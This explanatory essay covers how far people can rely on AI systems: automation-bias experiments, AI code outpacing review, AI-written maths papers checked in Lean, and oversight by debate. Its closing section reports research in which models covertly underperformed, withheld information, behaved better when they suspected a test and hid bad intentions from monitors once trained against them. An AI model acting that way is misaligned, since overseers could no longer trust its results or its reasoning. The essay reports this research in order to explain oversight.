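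A person can make a good AI system less accurate by choosing which of its answers to follow. Suppose the system is right with probability *p*, and its user follows a share *f* of its right answers and rejects a share *r* of its wrong ones. She makes the appropriate choice with probability *pf* + (1 − *p*)*r*. If she always followed the system, that probability would be *p*. Being selective therefore improves on always following it only if *p* is less than *r* ÷ (*r* + 1 − *f*).

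The participants who received money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment followed 92.2% of right answers and rejected 42.3% of wrong ones. At those rates, being selective is better than accepting every answer only if the system is right less than about 84% of the time. With a system that is right 90% of the time, they would make the appropriate choice 87% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who accepted everything. Participants without money or feedback followed 87.6% of right answers and rejected 20% of wrong ones, which lowers the threshold to about 62%. People would probably reject fewer answers from a system they knew to be better, but they would still have to be very good at spotting its mistakes to improve on it.

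### When AI corrects a human expert

A client who never sees her adviser's AI system may sometimes learn that it has corrected him. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to play students in a simulated meeting with a course adviser. The meeting went smoothly for some participants, while for others the adviser at first failed to notice that they had chosen a course they couldn't take. He then found the mistake by checking a rule book or running an AI tool, or an AI system monitoring the meeting pointed it out. Everyone ended up with a correct schedule.

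People who had seen the adviser make a mistake considered him less expert, less honest and less well-meaning, and were less willing to use him again. But catching the mistake didn't increase their trust in the AI system. It also made no significant difference whether the adviser ran the AI tool or the system stepped in by itself. The fall in trust looked smaller when AI was involved, but the difference could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects.

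This response is fairer than it sounds. The mistake showed that the adviser could miss something important, but a single correct warning is little evidence of how many mistakes the AI system would miss. The AI system was also always right in this experiment, so people never had to compare its mistakes with the adviser's. No version of the experiment had a human colleague correct the adviser, so it is unclear whether a colleague would have received more credit.

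The result could still affect how advisers behave. If the director's outside firm tells her that its AI system found a mistake in a draft opinion, she has good reason to think the final version is better than the draft. But if she trusts the firm less for telling her, the firm may decide not to tell her next time.

### What helps, and by how much

Jones and colleagues found that people learn how far to rely on an AI adviser if they find out the right answers. In their first two experiments, participants had five conversations with an AI system, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a system that had always been right persuaded 95% of them in the fifth, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Without that feedback, the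 figures were 90% and 89%.

People have sometimes learned which human advisers to rely on without feedback, when the advisers gave only a number. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, which Jones and colleagues describe, participants guessed the dates of historical events and came to rely more on better advisers without being told the right dates. A guess that the US constitution was signed in 1450 shows that an adviser knows little history, but an AI system that can argue at length may make an equally bad answer sound reasonable.

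The third experiment was a harder test. In the last conversation, the AI system always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and was very sure of. The table compares the effect of feedback in that conversation with the results of offering money:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues: feedback | Gave up a right answer to an AI system that had always been wrong | 48% | 21% |
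| Jones and colleagues: feedback | Gave up a right answer to an AI system that had always been right | 38% | 67% |
| Shaw and Nave: money and feedback | Rejected the AI system's wrong answers | 20% | 42% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, experiment 3: money | Questions right with a usually wrong AI system | 11% | 16% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, experiment 4: money | Questions right with a usually wrong AI system | 7% | 14% |

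Feedback more than halved the harm done by a bad adviser. But it also made people much more likely to give up a right answer when a good adviser made its first mistake. They had learned how often the adviser was right, but not how to recognise when it was wrong. Knowing how often an adviser is right can still be useful, since someone who follows a source that is nearly always right will seldom be misled.

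Jones and colleagues also found that people gave up a correct answer in 42% of conversations, but in only 17% of cases where the AI system just stated its answer. A user who reads only the answer may therefore be harder to mislead, but also harder to correct when she is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

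Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that required users to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI system's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did but didn't eliminate it, and people tended to dislike the ones that helped most.

The director already has plenty of money at stake, so a bonus for accuracy would add little. She seldom gets feedback on her claims, but her specialist's marks on the 20 past questions can provide some. She should ask him which answers were wrong as well as how many. If all four mistakes were about redesigns of old machines, she could ask him about redesigns and follow the system on other questions. But a pattern in only four mistakes may be a coincidence, so he would need to mark more answers about redesigns before she relied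 on it.

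## Relying on work that no one involved can check

If the finance director doubts her specialist's marks on the AI system's answers, she can pay another tax adviser to mark them again. Many safeguards on human experts depend on someone being able to check their work, even if no one ever does. A second dentist can look at the same X-ray, and an opposing lawyer can look up the cited cases. But AI systems may produce more work than qualified people have time to check, or work so difficult that hardly anyone can follow it.

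### When there is too much to read

Before a change goes into a company's software, a colleague normally reads it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a software company whose chief technology officer gave the engineers a year, starting in June 2025, to double output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-written.

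The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to read. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

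Developers submitted 310 changes for every 100 they had submitted before. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People carefully reviewed more changes than before, but these made up a much smaller share of the total.

The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat. Perhaps the AI-written code was good, or the AI reviewers caught its faults, or human reviewers had never caught many. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many problems, including code that works but is hard to maintain.

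*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at about 2,100 public code repositories, most of them from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

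The company's engineers could have checked any one of these changes but didn't have time to check them all. If they carefully read 100 randomly chosen unreviewed changes and found no serious fault, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the other unreviewed changes had one. Random sampling doesn't work when the engineers can't recognise a fault even after a careful reading.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

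On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased AI model and covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning. At 40 hours per manuscript, one referee would need about 16 working years to read them all.

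In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it outright as a journal editor. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already available to the public, about the results, and it called at least one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination". A weaker model may reject a proof only because it can't follow it, so that verdict is hard to use.

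### A proof that needs no trust in its author

OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language. Mathematicians ordinarily skip steps that they expect readers to fill in, but a proof in Lean has to include every definition and step, written precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program then checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from results it has already accepted, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

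This turns an indirect check into a direct one. As with the factors of 8,051, someone who runs a Lean proof doesn't need to know whether its author was honest, competent or human. She does have to trust the checking program, but she can run several written by different people.

An extreme case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the Lean proof is 17 million lines long and came without an ordinary written paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the result before anyone understands why it is true.

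### What the computer doesn't check

A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement written in Lean, so a person still has to judge whether that statement means what people think it means. In October, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the official problem description excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI had proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties. If that is right, the announcement would be misleading even if every line of the Lean code were valid.

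The written paper may also differ from the Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative when x is 0. The model produced a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

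They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For example, one estimate in the paper requires information about four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who want to use the paper's ideas still have to check the paper.

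Lean also doesn't check whether a result is original. Scientific American reported that experts who read nearly 250 pages discovered that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used other mathematicians' ideas without properly citing them.

### The manuscripts without a formal proof

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers had only the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper's construction.

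OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some because of problems in their proofs, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them.

At the end of November, Infobae was still reporting three withdrawals among the 722 manuscripts, or about 0.4%. Nobody has said how many of the manuscripts experts have read, so the few withdrawals don't show that the error rate is low. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

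AI may reduce this backlog, since models can write the Lean versions too. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and verifying it took only another 17, according to Mint. But this helps only where people can state the question exactly. The director could ask for a formal proof that a redesign qualifies for the research credit if it meets certain conditions, but the proof could not establish that her engineers were uncertain about the design when they started.

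### When the judges already know the question

People can sometimes judge work that no computer can check. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave the research question from each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' own authors, who knew the questions unusually well, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

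The authors rejected both AI papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One of the researchers, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals, found they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

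The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two projects are a very small sample. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could give specific reasons for rejecting the papers. Ordinary reviewers are much less dependable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

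The agents' own AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The rejections therefore don't show that the AI reviewers can recognise good research.

Such a test also needs people who have already answered the question. They would be harder to find for research that goes beyond what any human team has done. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for a judge to supervise a source that knows more than the judge does.

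### Splitting the work into parts

Someone who can't check a whole answer may be able to check its parts. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to train a model to summarise novels. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had a summary of the whole book. People could judge each step by comparing a short text with its summary, without reading the novel.

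The results also exposed a weakness in the method. A summary can be faithful to every passage and still miss what the story is about. People who had read the books gave the best model's summaries at least 6 out of 7 only around 5% of the time, while human-written summaries averaged about 6.

The director could split her question about the research credit in a similar way. Her engineers can say what they didn't know when they started and which designs they tried. The accounts department can confirm what the company spent. But that still leaves the legal question.

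Spot checks are also unreliable for long arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others. Anyone who checks a few steps will almost certainly find nothing wrong, but the chance that all 1,000 are right is only about 37%.

### Setting two systems against each other

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, suggested having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, with one defending an answer and the other attacking it. The opponent has a reason to point out any mistake, so the judge doesn't have to find it herself. If the opponent can always say which half of a disputed argument contains the mistake, it can narrow 1,000 steps to a single step in ten rounds, and the judge has to assess only that step.

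Irving and his colleagues tested debate between two programs using pictures of handwritten digits. Both programs could see the whole picture, but the judge, an image classifier, could see only the six pixels they chose to reveal. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six pixels chosen at random.

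In later experiments, people judged answers to questions about stories they couldn't read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues reported that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% of the time after hearing from one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate instead. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who heard no arguments.

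In these experiments, the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see that the quotations were real. Debate may have worked largely by directing the judges' attention to the few lines that settled the question. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that debate beat a single adviser on a wide range of tasks. But when the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, debate was much less consistent in improving on the judge's unaided answers.

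In a 2025 study, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants' judgements were between four and ten percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after a conversation with one, which is an encouraging but modest improvement.

Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about ten points out of 11. Oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when the weaker system had to find a flaw that the stronger one had hidden in code. The rates fell further when the overseen system was even stronger.

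An honest debater may also be unable to find the mistake and show it to the judge, because it can be confident that a conclusion is false without knowing which of 1,000 plausible steps is wrong. In 2025, Irving and two colleagues proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain mathematical assumptions, but nobody has shown that real arguments usually satisfy them.

### Opposed expert witnesses

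Courts have long used a similar method. Each side in a lawsuit can hire an expert and have its lawyer question the other side's expert in front of a judge or jury who may know nothing about the subject. The lawyer can consult the side's own expert about what to ask, so someone competent is looking for mistakes in the evidence.

But hiring experts to oppose each other also affects what they say. In 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues reported paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk ratings than those who believed they were working for the defence. A jury that hears two such experts learns the best points on each side, but can't assume the truth lies halfway between them.

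Researchers can test debate between AI models on thousands of questions with known answers, whereas courts seldom find out whether a jury believed the right expert. But two copies of a model will tend to make the same mistakes, and those shared mistakes will go unchallenged.

The director could still use a small version of this method by asking the AI system for the strongest case against the claim and having her specialist answer it in writing. If the dispute depended on whether the engineers had tested a prototype before June, she could check their notes, but if it depended on what a phrase in the statute meant, she would have two good arguments and still not know which was right.

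### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

People often trust a source on questions they can't check because it has been right on questions they could check. Someone who has seen astronomers predict eclipses to the minute will probably believe what they say about the inside of a star. The same reasoning could apply to an AI model. If it has been right about thousands of theorems that the proof checker Lean could check, it seems reasonable to trust it somewhat on theorems that nobody has formalised.

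The case for relying on such work is stronger if it can be checked but checking all of it would be too expensive. A tax firm could choose 50 of an AI system's hardest answers at random and have three specialists spend a week on each. The firm would then have a record of the system's accuracy on hard questions as well as easy ones, and the unchecked hard answers should be about as good as those in the sample.

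One objection is that a track record takes time to build. To be 95% confident that a source is wrong less than 1% of the time, people need about 300 right answers in a row. The tax authority may take years to decide whether a claim was sound, and by then developers will probably have replaced the model that recommended it. Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to test newer models when they published their results. A new version may be better, but its predecessor's record doesn't prove that it is. A human adviser also changes, though rarely so much in a few months.

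The other objection is that a good record on some tasks may not carry over to others. Developers train models partly on tasks that a computer can mark, so a model may become very good at those and improve much less at everything else. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they wrote working code but were poor judges of which findings were worth publishing. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models that solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. Human experts can have the same weakness, as Tetlock's political forecasters did.

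Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on checkable questions. On uncheckable ones, it may also be right 99% of the time, or only 60% because it has learned mainly what passes the tests. Its record on checkable questions would look the same in either case, so however long the record gets, it can't show which is true. People who start out thinking the two equally likely should expect about 80% accuracy on the uncheckable questions. To improve that estimate, they need another kind of evidence, such as an intensive check of a sample of those questions.

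OpenAI's manuscripts show how easily people could misread such a record. Every result with an accepted Lean proof is correct as stated in Lean, but we can infer little from this about the error rate of the others, because a false result can never have an accepted proof. A better test would be to pick 50 unformalised results at random, try to formalise them all, and count how many are wrong. Even then, some attempts would fail only because the proof was hard to translate.

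### Behaving differently when nobody is checking

All these methods assume that a source behaves much the same whether or not somebody is checking. Human advisers often don't, but their temptations are familiar. They want money, less work or a client's approval, and the director can look for signs of each. Random checks work on a tax firm because it can't tell which of its opinions somebody will check.

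Testing is not a reliable safeguard when a machine can detect the test and change its behaviour. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The tests accurately measured what the cars emitted under test conditions, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

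Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made cars that ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road, but a language model might learn something similar without anyone intending it, if training rewards it for satisfying its examiners. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, reported that leading models from several developers sometimes acted covertly in tests, for example by deliberately doing badly or withholding information. Further training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But models also became more likely to mention in their written reasoning that someone might be testing them, and they behaved better when they mentioned it, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI said it had no evidence that models in public use could suddenly begin scheming in seriously harmful ways.

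Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. OpenAI reported in 2025 that this revealed far more misconduct than looking only at the model's actions. But when OpenAI trained a model not to express bad intentions, the model sometimes kept misbehaving but stopped mentioning it. Reasoning that describes a plan to cheat is therefore strong evidence against a model, while innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence in its favour.

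Kirgis and colleagues looked for cheating in the agents' records and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents that they were being evaluated, so these results are better evidence of what the agents could do than of what they would do unobserved.

Researchers discovered the excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars by driving them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached. The director's specialist could similarly put his 20 past questions to the AI system as employees would normally word them, mixed in with their other requests and without mentioning a test. That would make it harder for the system to treat the questions differently from ordinary requests, though he could use only questions whose answers he already knew.
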